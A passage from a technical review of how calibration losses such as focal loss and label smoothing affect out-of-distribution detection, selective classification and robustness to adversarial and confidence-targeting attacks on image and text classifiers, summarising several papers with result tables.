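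The table gives AUROC in percent. It shows temperature scaling only for cross-entropy, because scaling changed the other columns by less than half a point.

| Network | Pictures to detect | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | Label smoothing, ε = 0.05 | Focal loss, γ = 3 | Scheduled focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | SVHN | 61.71 | 59.66 | 68.68 | 96.74 | 90.83 |
| Wide-ResNet | SVHN | 96.82 | 97.62 | 84.63 | 98.19 | 98.29 |
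| ResNet-110 | Noisy CIFAR-10 | 77.53 | 75.16 | 72.17 | 82.27 | 85.05 |
| Wide-ResNet | Noisy CIFAR-10 | 81.06 | 80.68 | 71.10 | 82.17 | 87.05 |

Both versions of focal loss beat cross-entropy in every row, with and without scaling. Label smoothing did worse than cross-entropy in three of the four rows. On the Wide-ResNet, the network trained with label smoothing ranked a house number as more familiar than a CIFAR-10 picture in 15.4% of pairs, compared with 3.2% with cross-entropy.

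The exception is the ResNet-110 on SVHN, where label smoothing beat cross-entropy by 7 points. Neither network did well, since guessing scores 50%. Cross-entropy scored 35 points higher on the Wide-ResNet, so architecture mattered more than the loss on SVHN. The table gives one figure per combination, with no measure of how much results vary between training runs. That variation may be large, because focal loss with γ = 3 and the schedule, which differ only on badly fitted examples, are 6 points apart on the ResNet-110.

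Training on the Brier score instead of cross-entropy also helped. It reached 94.80 on SVHN with the ResNet-110, better than scheduled focal loss, and beat focal loss with γ = 3 on the noisy images with both networks.

Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that networks trained with focal loss can detect unfamiliar inputs where temperature scaling fails. Their figures support this, but temperature scaling is not meant for detection. It made the cross-entropy networks slightly worse at detection in three rows and slightly better in one, which is about what one would expect from a correction that mostly preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence.

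### What the noisy pictures measure

The two noisy rows are limited evidence that focal loss keeps its calibration under shift, although other papers often cite them for this. Mukhoti and colleagues tested only one kind of corruption, Gaussian noise, at the highest of five severities, and measured AUROC instead of calibration error.

The distinction matters because every noisy picture still has a correct label. Suppose two networks are both 95% accurate on clean pictures. On noisy ones, network A is 90% accurate with 90% average confidence, and network B is 40% accurate with 40% average confidence. Both can be perfectly calibrated, and A is far more useful, but B would get the higher AUROC because its confidence differs more between clean and noisy pictures. A network unaffected by noise would have an AUROC of 50%.

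A high AUROC on noisy pictures can therefore mean that the network became suitably less confident or that the noise reduced its accuracy more. The detection table omits accuracy on the noisy pictures, so readers can't use it to tell these explanations apart. The SVHN rows do not have this problem, because every prediction on a house-number picture is wrong. The ECE measurements in the previous section are the relevant evidence on calibration under corruption.

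### Dual focal loss

Tao, Dong and Xu (2023) ran the same two tests on a 50-layer ResNet and on a DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of the earlier ones. They were proposing a variant called dual focal loss. Besides the probability $p$ of the correct label, their variant uses $q$, the highest probability among the labels that rank below the correct one:

$$L = -(1 - p + q)^\gamma \log p.$$

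For an example with $p$ = 0.6 and γ = 3, ordinary focal loss gives a weight of 0.064 however the network divides the remaining 0.4 among the other classes. Dual focal loss gives a weight of 0.51 if one other class has all of the 0.4 and 0.09 if nine classes share it equally. It therefore puts more weight on examples where another class has a probability close to $p$. On clean CIFAR-10 images, dual focal loss lowered the ResNet's unscaled ECE from 1.55 to 0.46.

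| Network | Pictures to detect | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | Label smoothing, ε = 0.05 | Inverse focal loss | Scheduled focal loss | Dual focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SVHN | 94.32 | 94.56 | 78.88 | 92.41 | 92.48 | 94.34 |
| DenseNet-121 | SVHN | 84.43 | 81.57 | 78.79 | 74.08 | 89.59 | 93.78 |
| ResNet-50 | Noisy CIFAR-10 | 86.23 | 86.03 | 72.01 | 77.81 | 89.45 | 87.93 |
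| DenseNet-121 | Noisy CIFAR-10 | 87.61 | 86.41 | 73.67 | 76.72 | 89.47 | 89.56 |

In the original table, the "Weight Decay" column is the cross-entropy baseline, as the text of the paper explains. The table above omits the columns for the Brier score loss and for a loss with a built-in calibration penalty, MMCE, because they are less reliable. In the paper's calibration results on newsgroup posts, the figures for these two losses are swapped relative to those that Mukhoti and colleagues reported.

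Label smoothing was again weaker, by 6 to 15 points in all four rows. Scheduled focal loss beat cross-entropy in three rows but was about 2 points worse on SVHN with the ResNet-50. Dual focal loss matched cross-entropy in that row and beat it in the others.

Inverse focal loss did worse than cross-entropy in every row, and temperature scaling widened the gap in three of them. Wang and colleagues designed this loss to make networks easier to recalibrate. A network that is easy to recalibrate on clean data can therefore still be poor at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

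Across the two papers, scheduled focal loss did better than cross-entropy in seven of eight comparisons, and label smoothing did worse in seven of eight. The comparisons are not independent, because Tao and colleagues used the earlier paper's code, training recipe and some of its trained networks. Both papers use only CIFAR-10 as familiar data, so the results may not carry over to larger images, more classes or pretrained networks.

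### Label smoothing at every strength

Testing only ε = 0.05 does not show whether a different smoothing strength would help detection. Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, tried a range of strengths on a Wide-ResNet, with SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in turn as the familiar data. The unfamiliar images came from five other datasets, including handwritten digits and photographs of rooms and buildings.

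Label smoothing lowered the AUROC at every strength tested, and more so at larger strengths. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the AUROC began to fall steeply at about the point where ε passed the value with the lowest ECE. Choosing ε for calibration therefore avoided the steepest drop but still lowered the AUROC. The paper is a short workshop study, but it varied the familiar data and the strength, which the focal loss papers did not.

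Lee and Cheon offer two explanations. One compares label smoothing with outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about unrelated pictures by setting an equal target probability for every label. Label smoothing adds the same uniform target, with weight ε, to the familiar pictures. Familiar pictures therefore get a mild version of the training that outlier exposure reserves for unfamiliar ones, which makes the two kinds harder to tell apart.

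Their other explanation relies on distillation. Label smoothing is equivalent to distillation from a teacher that gives every familiar picture a uniform prediction, and such a teacher cannot detect unfamiliar ones. If students inherit their teacher's detection ability, a network trained with label smoothing will also detect unfamiliar pictures poorly.

Experiments support the premise that students inherit the teacher's ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Lee and Cheon fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 teacher with outlier exposure on Tiny-ImageNet, then trained students on CIFAR-10 alone, using the teacher's outputs as soft labels. With SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the teacher scored 94.19, a student with the same architecture 94.50, and a DenseNet student with about half as many weights 94.19. The students had never seen an outlier, so the ability must have come through the soft labels. This shows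 that a target's probabilities for the wrong classes can affect detection, but not that a uniform share of ε causes the drop under label smoothing.

The same experiments include another case in which detection and calibration did not improve together. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, outlier exposure, which is meant to improve detection, raised the ECE on clean test images from 12.06 to 14.79. The student that learned from the exposed network had an ECE of 10.61.

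### Tight clusters and capped logits

A network's last layer computes the logits from features, a list of numbers that summarise the input. If the features are all close to zero, the logits and the gaps between them are small, so confidence is low. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that the features of unfamiliar pictures tend to lie nearer to zero than those of familiar ones, even with plain cross-entropy training. A plot from a network with only two features shows this pattern for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The size of the logits therefore carries information about how familiar an input is.

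Label smoothing can erase some of the information that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. With ten labels and ε = 0.1, the training loss is lowest at a logit gap of 4.5, so training shrinks any larger gap. For example, if cross-entropy gives familiar pictures gaps between 8 and 14 and unfamiliar ones gaps between 3 and 7, every familiar picture has a larger gap than every unfamiliar one. If smoothing moves the familiar gaps to between 3.5 and 5 and the unfamiliar ones to between 2.5 and 4.5, the two groups overlap. This happens because smoothing shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones, which is also how it hinders recalibration on clean data. Temperature scaling would keep the groups separate because it shrinks all gaps by the same factor.

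Smoothing also packs the features of each class into the tight clusters seen on clean data, which *MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain. An unfamiliar image whose features fall in or near a cluster is then almost indistinguishable, at the last layer, from a typical member of the class.

Zhou and colleagues trace part of the problem to what smoothing does when the network is wrong. The term that label smoothing adds to cross-entropy equals

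$$\varepsilon\,\Bigl(z_y - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k\Bigr),$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct label and the sum runs over all $K$ logits. When the correct label has the highest logit, this penalises a large lead and restrains confidence. When another label is ahead, the same term falls as the correct logit drops further behind. Zhou and colleagues call this part error amplification.

For example, suppose three labels have logits 1, 3 and 0, the first label is correct, and ε = 0.1. Cross-entropy pushes the correct logit up with a strength of 0.89, and label smoothing with a strength of 0.82. The network still corrects its mistake, but more slowly, so "amplification" overstates the effect on a single step, though the effect could add up over a long training run. In an ImageNet experiment with a small vision transformer, the restraining part alone raised accuracy from 74.21% to 75.98%,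 and the amplifying part alone lowered it to 73.63%. These are accuracy results, so they support the account of the loss but don't test detection of unfamiliar inputs.

None of this explains why focal loss helps. Focal loss also narrows the range of the largest logits, as Tao and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10, yet models trained with it usually detect unfamiliar pictures better than models trained with cross-entropy. Inverse focal loss pushes logits further apart, but models trained with it detect unfamiliar pictures worse. A wide range of logits is therefore not enough for good detection. Mukhoti and colleagues expected focal loss to help because it limits the growth of the weights, which might make the features more robust, but their detection experiment does not isolate that cause.

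They did not include the entropy penalty, and neither did Tao and colleagues or Lee and Cheon. The algebra suggests that the penalty would have little effect on detection at β = 0.1 but might harm it at β = 1 or above, as label smoothing does.

### Declining the least confident answers

Ranking also matters when every input belongs to a known class. In selective classification, a network answers only when its confidence is above a cut-off and leaves the rest to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering all confidences without changing their order doesn't affect the trade-off between coverage and risk either, because the engineer can lower the cut-off to match.

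Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network that labels each pixel of street scenes. In each setting they varied only the strength of label smoothing. Smoothing slightly reduced errors when the networks answered every input. As the networks answered a smaller share of inputs, the smoothed ones became worse than those trained with cross-entropy, and stronger smoothing made them worse still. When at most 1% of answers on ImageNet could be wrong, the smoothed networks could answer almost nothing.

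The damage was greater on unfamiliar-looking inputs. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and had each network classify only the 10% it was most confident about, roughly 9,090 pictures. The table gives the results for the ResNet-50.

| Training | Sketches among the answers | Errors on those sketches | Errors on the photographs | Errors overall |
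|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1,148 | 6.4% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 1,666 | 17.8% | 2.3% | 5.2% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.2 | 2,280 | 24.1% | 3.3% | 8.5% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.3 | 2,362 | 27.4% | 3.8% | 10.0% |

With the common default of ε = 0.1, the network made nearly three times as many errors at the same coverage. It answered more of the sketches and got a larger share of them wrong. The vision transformer showed the same pattern less strongly, and its overall errors rose from 1.4% to 2.9% at ε = 0.1. This result matters more than an AUROC on noisy pictures to an engineer who uses confidence to filter shifted inputs, because it counts only wrong answers as failures.

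In smaller tests, label smoothing also worsened selective classification for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, an older type of text network on film reviews, and small networks on two tables of customer data. The effect on the customer data was weaker and the measurements were noisier.

Focal loss also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than cross-entropy in Singh and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10.1. A network can therefore be good at ranking house numbers below animals but poor at ranking the animals it misclassifies below those it classifies correctly.

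### Why smoothing spoils the order, and a repair

In theory, smoothing should not disturb the order at all. If a network fitted its smoothed targets perfectly, every confidence would shrink towards the uniform distribution by the same rule, and the ranking would survive. The trouble arises because networks fit some inputs better than others. Xia and colleagues compared the gradients of the two losses and found that smoothing adds a downward push on the highest logit of

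$$\varepsilon\,(1 - e) - \frac{\varepsilon}{K},$$

where $e$ is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. With ε = 0.1 and a thousand labels, the push is 0.1 when the prediction is certainly right, 0.05 when it has an even chance and almost zero when it is certainly wrong.

A network can have the same confidence on two pictures even though it classifies one correctly and is badly wrong about the other. Label smoothing lowers the top logit for the correctly classified picture but barely lowers it for the other, so the mistake moves up the ranking relative to the correct prediction. The derivation concerns training, but results on held-out ImageNet pictures matched it. Among predictions with similar confidence, the network trained with label smoothing had higher top logits on its errors than on its correct predictions, while cross-entropy training produced little difference.

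This leaves a trace that an engineer can use after training. Logit normalisation, which Xia and colleagues took from earlier work, subtracts the mean from the logits, divides them by their overall size and uses the largest result as the score in place of confidence:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\bigl(\sum_k |z_k|^r\bigr)^{1/r}},$$

with $z_k$ now the logits after subtracting the mean. The exponent $r$ comes from a search over the whole numbers from 1 to 8 on held-out data. Suppose the two highest logits are 12 and 10 for one ImageNet picture and 15 and 13 for another, with all the others near zero. Softmax gives both a confidence of about 88%. With $r$ = 4, their scores are 0.91 and 0.89, so the picture with the higher top logit now ranks as less certain. In a smoothed network, that picture is more likely to be an error.

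The repair brought the smoothed networks close to the cross-entropy ones at low coverage and kept their accuracy at full coverage. It hardly changed the cross-entropy networks, whose top logits contain no such trace. It did not fix every mistake; in one street scene, a large mislabelled area kept its high rank.

The new score helps order answers, but it isn't a probability, so it doesn't improve calibration. Xia and colleagues left to future work how label smoothing affects the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Their results give reason not to assume that one score suits both detecting unfamiliar inputs and ordering answers. Energy, a detection score that combines all the logits, ranked right and wrong answers much less well than plain confidence did, and label smoothing made its ranking even worse.

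## Experiments with adversarial attacks

Label smoothing makes attacks on text classifiers succeed less often, and it lowers the classifiers' confidence in the errors that remain. On images, label smoothing alone gave no protection against a strong attack, and part of the gain from combining it with noisy training images disappeared when the attack got stronger. Two other training methods gave almost no protection against attacks that distort a model's confidence without changing its answer.

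An attack can therefore test whether a loss makes the network's answer harder to change, lowers the network's confidence in the errors that an attack causes, or keeps confidence accurate when an attack targets only the confidence. The evidence below comes from five studies published between 2019 and 2024, none of which trains a network with focal loss or an entropy penalty.

### Attacks on text classifiers

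Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned two pretrained language models, BERT and the smaller DistilBERT, with and without label smoothing. The tasks were to label film reviews (SST-2) and restaurant reviews (Yelp) as positive or negative, to sort news stories into four topics (AG News), and to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither (SNLI).

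All the attacks replace words with others of similar meaning, so that a person would still give the text the same label. TextFooler and BAE are black-box attacks, which can only query the classifier and read its outputs. SemAttack and a method called the gradient-based attack are white-box attacks, which also use the classifier's gradients. The success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the classifier gets wrong after the attack.

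The table gives attack success rates for BERT in percent, first without label smoothing and then with it at ε = 0.45, much stronger than the usual 0.1.

| Dataset | TextFooler | BAE | SemAttack | Gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.4 → 88.9 | 57.1 → 53.4 | 86.4 → 54.1 | 98.4 → 82.9 |
| Yelp | 99.3 → 92.9 | 55.4 → 45.1 | 93.6 → 36.2 | 99.9 → 87.0 |
| AG News | 88.3 → 77.5 | 74.8 → 62.8 | 52.7 → 30.5 | 98.6 → 68.9 |
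| SNLI | 96.5 → 96.2 | 75.0 → 74.8 | 99.1 → 91.9 | 96.1 → 86.4 |

Label smoothing lowered the success rate of every attack and changed accuracy on unaltered text by less than one percentage point. Success rates fell most for the white-box attacks. For the black-box attacks on SNLI, they fell by less than the variation between training runs, which Yang and colleagues put at under 2%. TextFooler still turned most of the smoothed classifier's correct answers into wrong ones on every dataset.

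DistilBERT gave similar results. With a third model, ALBERT, label smoothing cut TextFooler's success rate on AG News from 77.7% to 56.7%, but on SST-2 it raised BAE's success rate from 60.2% to 65.0%.

The attacks' success rate fell as ε rose to 0.45 but no further beyond that. On AG News, ε = 0.1 gave BERT most of the benefit, lowering TextFooler's success rate from 88.3% to 78.4%. On SNLI, the same ε made both black-box attacks very slightly more successful. A variant that moves all of ε to the label with the lowest predicted probability gave success rates similar to those of ordinary smoothing.

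Yang and colleagues also trained classifiers on one dataset and attacked them on another with the same labels. Label smoothing mostly helped less in this setting. For BERT trained on SST-2 and attacked on Yelp, it lowered SemAttack's success rate from 95.8% to 68.2%, but TextFooler's only from 99.6% to 98.3%. For BERT trained on SNLI and attacked on MNLI, a broader collection of sentence pairs, the success rates of all three attacks fell by 1 to 2 points. Accuracy on unaltered MNLI text also fell, from 73.4% to 72.1%.

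### Confidence in the errors

When an attack succeeds, the answer is wrong, so any confidence in it is too high. The next table gives BERT's average confidence in these wrong answers, without and with label smoothing. The last column is the confidence that minimizes the smoothed training loss, calculated from the label smoothing formula.

| Dataset | TextFooler | BAE | SemAttack | Gradient-based attack | Ceiling from smoothing |
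|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 78.4 → 63.6 | 86.9 → 68.4 | 80.1 → 64.6 | 98.8 → 76.4 | 77.5 |
| Yelp | 64.9 → 55.4 | 68.3 → 57.4 | 74.5 → 60.2 | 99.2 → 76.5 | 77.5 |
| AG News | 59.0 → 42.5 | 60.7 → 44.0 | 62.3 → 45.0 | 95.4 → 63.3 | 66.3 |
| SNLI | 68.3 → 52.6 | 76.1 → 57.4 | 75.4 → 58.0 | 60.0 → 37.3 | 70.0 |

Smoothing lowered confidence in every cell, and also across domains, by 7 to 14 points for the two transfers above. The source of the reduction is clearest under the gradient-based attack, where the smoothed classifier's confidence in its errors was within about 3 points of the ceiling on three of the four datasets. It was nearly as confident in these wrong answers as its training loss allows it to be in right ones. Smoothing had lowered the maximum confidence, but the classifier had not learned to be less sure of altered text.

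As with shifted images, temperature scaling can undo much of this reduction in confidence. Suppose the smoothed classifier's confidence on ordinary SST-2 reviews is 77.5%, the ceiling. It gets 92% of them right, so it is about 15 points underconfident, and a temperature of 0.50 would correct that. The same temperature raises its confidence in the errors from the gradient-based attack from 76% to 91%. Scaling would also change the unsmoothed classifier's 98.8% confidence, but Yang and colleagues did not include a temperature-scaled baseline.

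The reported figures are average confidence on successful attacks, not calibration error on all attacked texts. A rough bound on calibration error is still possible for SST-2. After the TextFooler attack, BERT classifies about 10% of the reviews correctly with label smoothing and 3% without it. With two labels, confidence can't fall below 50%, so the smoothed model is overconfident by at least 40 points on average. Smoothing makes the model less confident in its errors, but it is still far from calibrated under attack.

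The two black-box attacks stop as soon as the classifier's answer changes and are not designed to raise its confidence in the wrong answer. Their confidence figures therefore understate how confident a more determined attacker could make the classifier in its wrong answers.

### Why small gradients can look like robustness

Many attacks follow the gradient, which measures how the network's output responds to a tiny change in each part of the input. If the gradient is very small or points in an unhelpful direction, the attack can fail even though a damaging change exists close by. A low attack success rate may then reflect a weak attack rather than a robust network.

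Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, use a simple estimate that makes the problem easier to see. If $z_y$ is the logit of the correct label and $z_j$ that of a rival, the smallest change per pixel that makes the rival win is roughly

$$d \approx \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert_1}.$$

The numerator is the logit gap. The denominator is how much the gap closes when every pixel changes by one unit in the most damaging direction. With a gap of 3 that closes by 0.5 per unit, the prediction changes after 6 units.

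Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 halves both the gap and the denominator, to 1.5 and 0.25, so their ratio is still 6 units. Lowering confidence uniformly therefore does not protect the prediction. Label smoothing also shrinks the gap, so it helps only if it shrinks the denominator by a larger factor.

The estimate assumes that the rate stays constant. Suppose instead that training has flattened the network around a picture, so that the gap of 3 closes by only 0.1 per unit for the first 2 units and by 1 per unit after that. The formula uses the rate at the picture itself, so it gives a distance of 30 units. But the first 2 units close 0.2 of the gap and the next 2.8 units close the rest, so the answer changes after 4.8 units. An attack that relies on the small gradient at the starting point may stop too early.

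Researchers can check for this by giving the attack more steps, starting it from several random points, changing the quantity it tries to maximise, or using an attack that does not need gradients. A working attack should also reduce accuracy to zero when there is no limit on the size of the change.

Yang and colleagues do not discuss this objection, but some of their results bear on it. Smoothing usually also reduced the success of TextFooler and BAE, which do not need gradients, so small gradients can't explain the whole effect. They could explain some of the much larger drop for white-box attacks. On Yelp, smoothing cut SemAttack's success rate from 93.6% to 36.2%, but TextFooler's only from 99.3% to 92.9%. The comparison is not conclusive, because the two attacks do not allow exactly the same replacements. It does show that the smoothed classifier remained vulnerable to small changes of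 wording that SemAttack failed to find.

### Attacks on image classifiers

Shafahi and colleagues asked whether label smoothing could replace adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked versions of its training images. Adversarial training is one of the strongest known defences, but generating the attacks can make training 10 to 100 times slower.

On the MNIST handwritten digits, networks trained with label smoothing alone were over 99% accurate on clean images. Under a 40-step white-box attack, their accuracy was 0% at every ε tested without added noise (0.2 to 0.95). Shafahi and colleagues conclude that smoothing alone makes networks slightly less robust, because it shrinks the logit gap at least as much as it shrinks the gradients.

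Label smoothing became effective only when random noise was also added to the training images. Under the same attack, accuracy was about 12% with noise alone, 77% with noise and label smoothing (ε = 0.2), and 93% with adversarial training. The proposed explanation is that smoothing shrinks the gradients only around the training images, and noise extends the effect to the surrounding inputs, where attacked images lie.

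One experiment on CIFAR-10 compared adversarial training with label smoothing and logit squeezing (a penalty on large logits), each combined with noise. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The one-step attack (FGSM) uses the gradient once, while the 20-step attack recalculates it after each step. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last two columns, one attack tries to raise the cross-entropy and the other tries to close the gap between logits.

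| Training | Clean images | One step | 20 steps, cross-entropy | 20 steps, logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.95, weaker noise | 92.88 | 75.25 | 43.00 | 41.29 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.95, stronger noise | 90.70 | 64.77 | 53.93 | 40.68 |
| Logit squeezing, stronger noise | 90.49 | 72.08 | 52.30 | 49.73 |
| Adversarial training | 87.25 | 56.22 | 45.84 | 46.90 |

The smoothed network with stronger noise appears more robust than the adversarially trained one if the attack raises cross-entropy, and less robust if it targets the logit gap. An attacker can choose whichever method works better, so the lower figure in each row is the relevant one. By that measure, both smoothed networks are less robust than the adversarially trained one. The one-step attack is even more misleading, because the first smoothed network loses 32 points when the attack goes from one step to 20,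 while the adversarially trained network loses only 10.

Shafahi and colleagues tested for small gradients, using the network trained with logit squeezing and the stronger noise. An attack with no size limit reduced its accuracy to 0%, and a plot of the loss around eight images looked smooth. Starting the attack from nine random points lowered accuracy from 52.30% to 49.86%, and using 1,000 steps lowered it to 40.94%. They call these drops slight, but the second is over 11 points and, as they acknowledge, makes the network less robust than an adversarially trained one. The test suggests that the gradients were still usable, but that the 20-step attack had overstated the network's robustness.

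The study's label smoothing was also far too strong for calibration. With ten labels and ε = 0.95, the training loss is lowest at a confidence of 14.5%. A network with that confidence that classifies 93% of clean images correctly is underconfident by nearly 80 percentage points. The study measured accuracy under attack but not calibration, so it doesn't show how much recalibration could restore confidence.

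### Soft labels and feature space

Label smoothing is one of several methods that train with soft labels. Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and divides the label in proportion. Park, Kim and Lee (2024) compared all three on ImageNet in *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness*. They trained a ResNet-50 and a Swin-T, a vision transformer of similar size, and attacked them with the one-step FGSM.

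| Network | Training | Accuracy | ECE on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 76.1 | 7.4 | 67.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 77.1 | 4.2 | 61.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Mixup | 76.6 | 20.2 | 55.0 |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 78.0 | 16.9 | 55.2 |
| Swin-T | Cross-entropy | 75.8 | 9.5 | 83.9 |
| Swin-T | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 76.3 | 3.3 | 79.0 |
| Swin-T | Mixup | 78.2 | 1.3 | 71.9 |
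| Swin-T | CutMix | 78.7 | 5.0 | 77.1 |

In Park and colleagues' experiments, label smoothing improved calibration on clean images and lowered the attack's success rate by 5 to 6 points. Mixup protected the ResNet-50 better than label smoothing did but nearly tripled its ECE on clean images, probably by making it underconfident, so the two improvements need not go together. They did not measure ECE on the attacked images.

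They explain both improvements through the features fed to the last layer. Each class occupies a cone-shaped region of feature space that starts near the origin. A feature's direction mostly determines the predicted class, and its length mostly determines the confidence. Label smoothing cut the average feature length in the ResNet-50 from 0.62 to 0.29. Shortening a feature lowers the confidence without changing the predicted class, much as temperature scaling does.

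Soft labels also brought features closer to the central direction of their class. Near that direction, the gradient points back towards the origin, so following it lowers the confidence but keeps the feature inside the cone. Farther away, the gradient points towards the neighbouring class, so following it easily changes the prediction. On ImageNet, the features closest to the central direction had the lowest attack success rates.

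This explanation is open to the small-gradient objection, because it describes why one kind of attack moves features in a direction that doesn't help the attacker. An attack that tries to close the logit gap aims at the boundary with the neighbouring class, not at lower confidence. Park and colleagues did not test such an attack, a many-step attack or a gradient-free attack. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, smoothed networks looked much more robust under the one-step attack than they were, so a difference of 5 or 6 points under FGSM is weak evidence.

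With two labels, a network that fits focal loss perfectly is close to a cross-entropy network with all its logits divided by one number. Dividing the logits doesn't change how far an input must move to be misclassified, so focal loss would lower confidence in errors without making them rarer, unless it also changed the features the network learns. An entropy penalty with β = 0.1 barely changes confident predictions, so it should have even less effect. Both predictions come from algebra, and an attack experiment could easily contradict them.

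### Easily attacked inputs and overconfidence

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, used attacks to find which ordinary inputs a network is overconfident about. For each test image, they measured the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer. They sorted the images into ten equal groups by the size of this perturbation and compared confidence with accuracy in each group, for networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

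Accuracy and confidence both rose with the distance, and confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The hardest images to attack had an ECE close to zero. The easiest to attack were generally the most overconfident, except on ImageNet, where the very easiest group was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that the larger training set reduced overfitting there. Predicted probabilities for the easily attacked images also varied the most between five separately trained networks.

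They then adapted label smoothing so that each group gets its own strength. The method works as follows:

1. It sorts the training images into ten groups by how easily an attack changes the network's answer, and does the same with a held-out set.
2. It starts with ordinary one-hot targets in every group.
3. After each pass through the training data, it compares confidence with accuracy in each held-out group.
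4. If a group is overconfident, it lowers the target probability of the correct label for the matching training group, and if the group is underconfident, it raises it.

The update for a group's target $t$ is

$$t_{\text{new}} = t - \alpha\,(\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy}),$$

where α sets the step size. With α = 0.005, a group with 80% confidence and 60% accuracy has its target lowered by 0.001 after that pass. The method can't sort training images by confidence instead, because a network that has memorised its training set is close to 100% confident on nearly all of them.

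The table gives ECE in percentage points. Qin and colleagues did not report temperature scaling for the last two rows.

| Test images | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | Label smoothing | Smoothing by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 2.49 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 6.11 | 4.26 | 2.76 | 2.27 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 18.2 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 16.7 | – | 10.1 | 6.4 |
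| ImageNet, corrupted | 10.7 | – | 8.1 | 6.9 |

Smoothing by group had the lowest ECE in every row. The grouping seems to matter, because a version that learned, in the same way, a single strength for all images had a higher ECE, 9.6 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 8.0 on corrupted ImageNet. Smoothing by group has a smaller lead over temperature scaling than over cross-entropy. Its 13.2 on corrupted CIFAR-100 comes from a version that repeats the attacks during training. A version that needs less compute, because it attacks an ordinary network once beforehand, had an ECE of 14.2, about the same as temperature scaling's 14.0.

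The method partly addresses Han and colleagues' criticism that label smoothing treats easy and hard examples alike. It does not show that the resulting network is better calibrated under attack, because the attacks were used only to sort the images, and all the ECE figures come from clean or randomly corrupted ones. The link between robustness and calibration also does not establish that making a network harder to attack would improve its calibration. Easily attacked images lie near a boundary between classes, so their vulnerability and the network's poor calibration on them could both come from the images being hard to classify.

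### Attacks that change only the confidence

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied four attacks that change a network's confidence and leave every answer alone:

- An underconfidence attack lowers the confidence of every prediction.
- An overconfidence attack raises the confidence of every prediction.
- A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones.
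- A random confidence attack pushes each prediction towards a randomly chosen confidence, which makes the scores look more plausible but carry little information.

The table gives ECE in percentage points under black-box attacks on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). The datasets are CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, which contains photographs of German traffic signs.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy | Before attack | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration | Random confidence |
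|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 5.2 | 54.0 | 12.4 | 60.6 | 55.8 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 6.4 | 57.2 | 4.3 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 97.2% | 1.9 | 39.6 | 2.9 | 41.9 | 39.9 |
| ViT, GTSRB | 94.7% | 4.0 | 45.9 | 2.9 | 51.9 | 45.4 |

Three of the four attacks raised the ECE to around 40 or more without changing accuracy. The overconfidence attack was much less harmful to calibration because these networks are usually right, which leaves little room to be overconfident. It lowered the transformer's ECE on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, the transformer was 93.5% accurate with an average confidence of 88.2%, so raising its confidence moved it toward its accuracy.

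In the worst case, the ECE is $1 - q/K$, where $q$ is the accuracy and $K$ the number of labels. This happens when every wrong answer has 100% confidence, which contributes $1-q$, and every correct answer has the lowest confidence possible for a top answer, $1/K$, which contributes $q(1 - 1/K)$. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the worst case is 99.1%, but the attack reached 60.6%. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited number of attack steps. Their underconfidence attack also aims to make the top two labels equally likely, which can leave a confidence of almost 50%, far above $1/K$.

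Lowering confidence usually took fewer queries than raising it by the same number of points. Starting from 90% on CIFAR-100, lowering the ResNet-50's confidence by 10 points took 8.5 queries on average, and trying to raise it by 10 points took 36.5. Methods for detecting ordinary attacks also worked less well on these attacks on confidence. On CIFAR-100, one detector's AUROC fell from 90.1 for an ordinary black-box attack to 54.2 for the version that lowers confidence.

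### Defences against attacks on confidence

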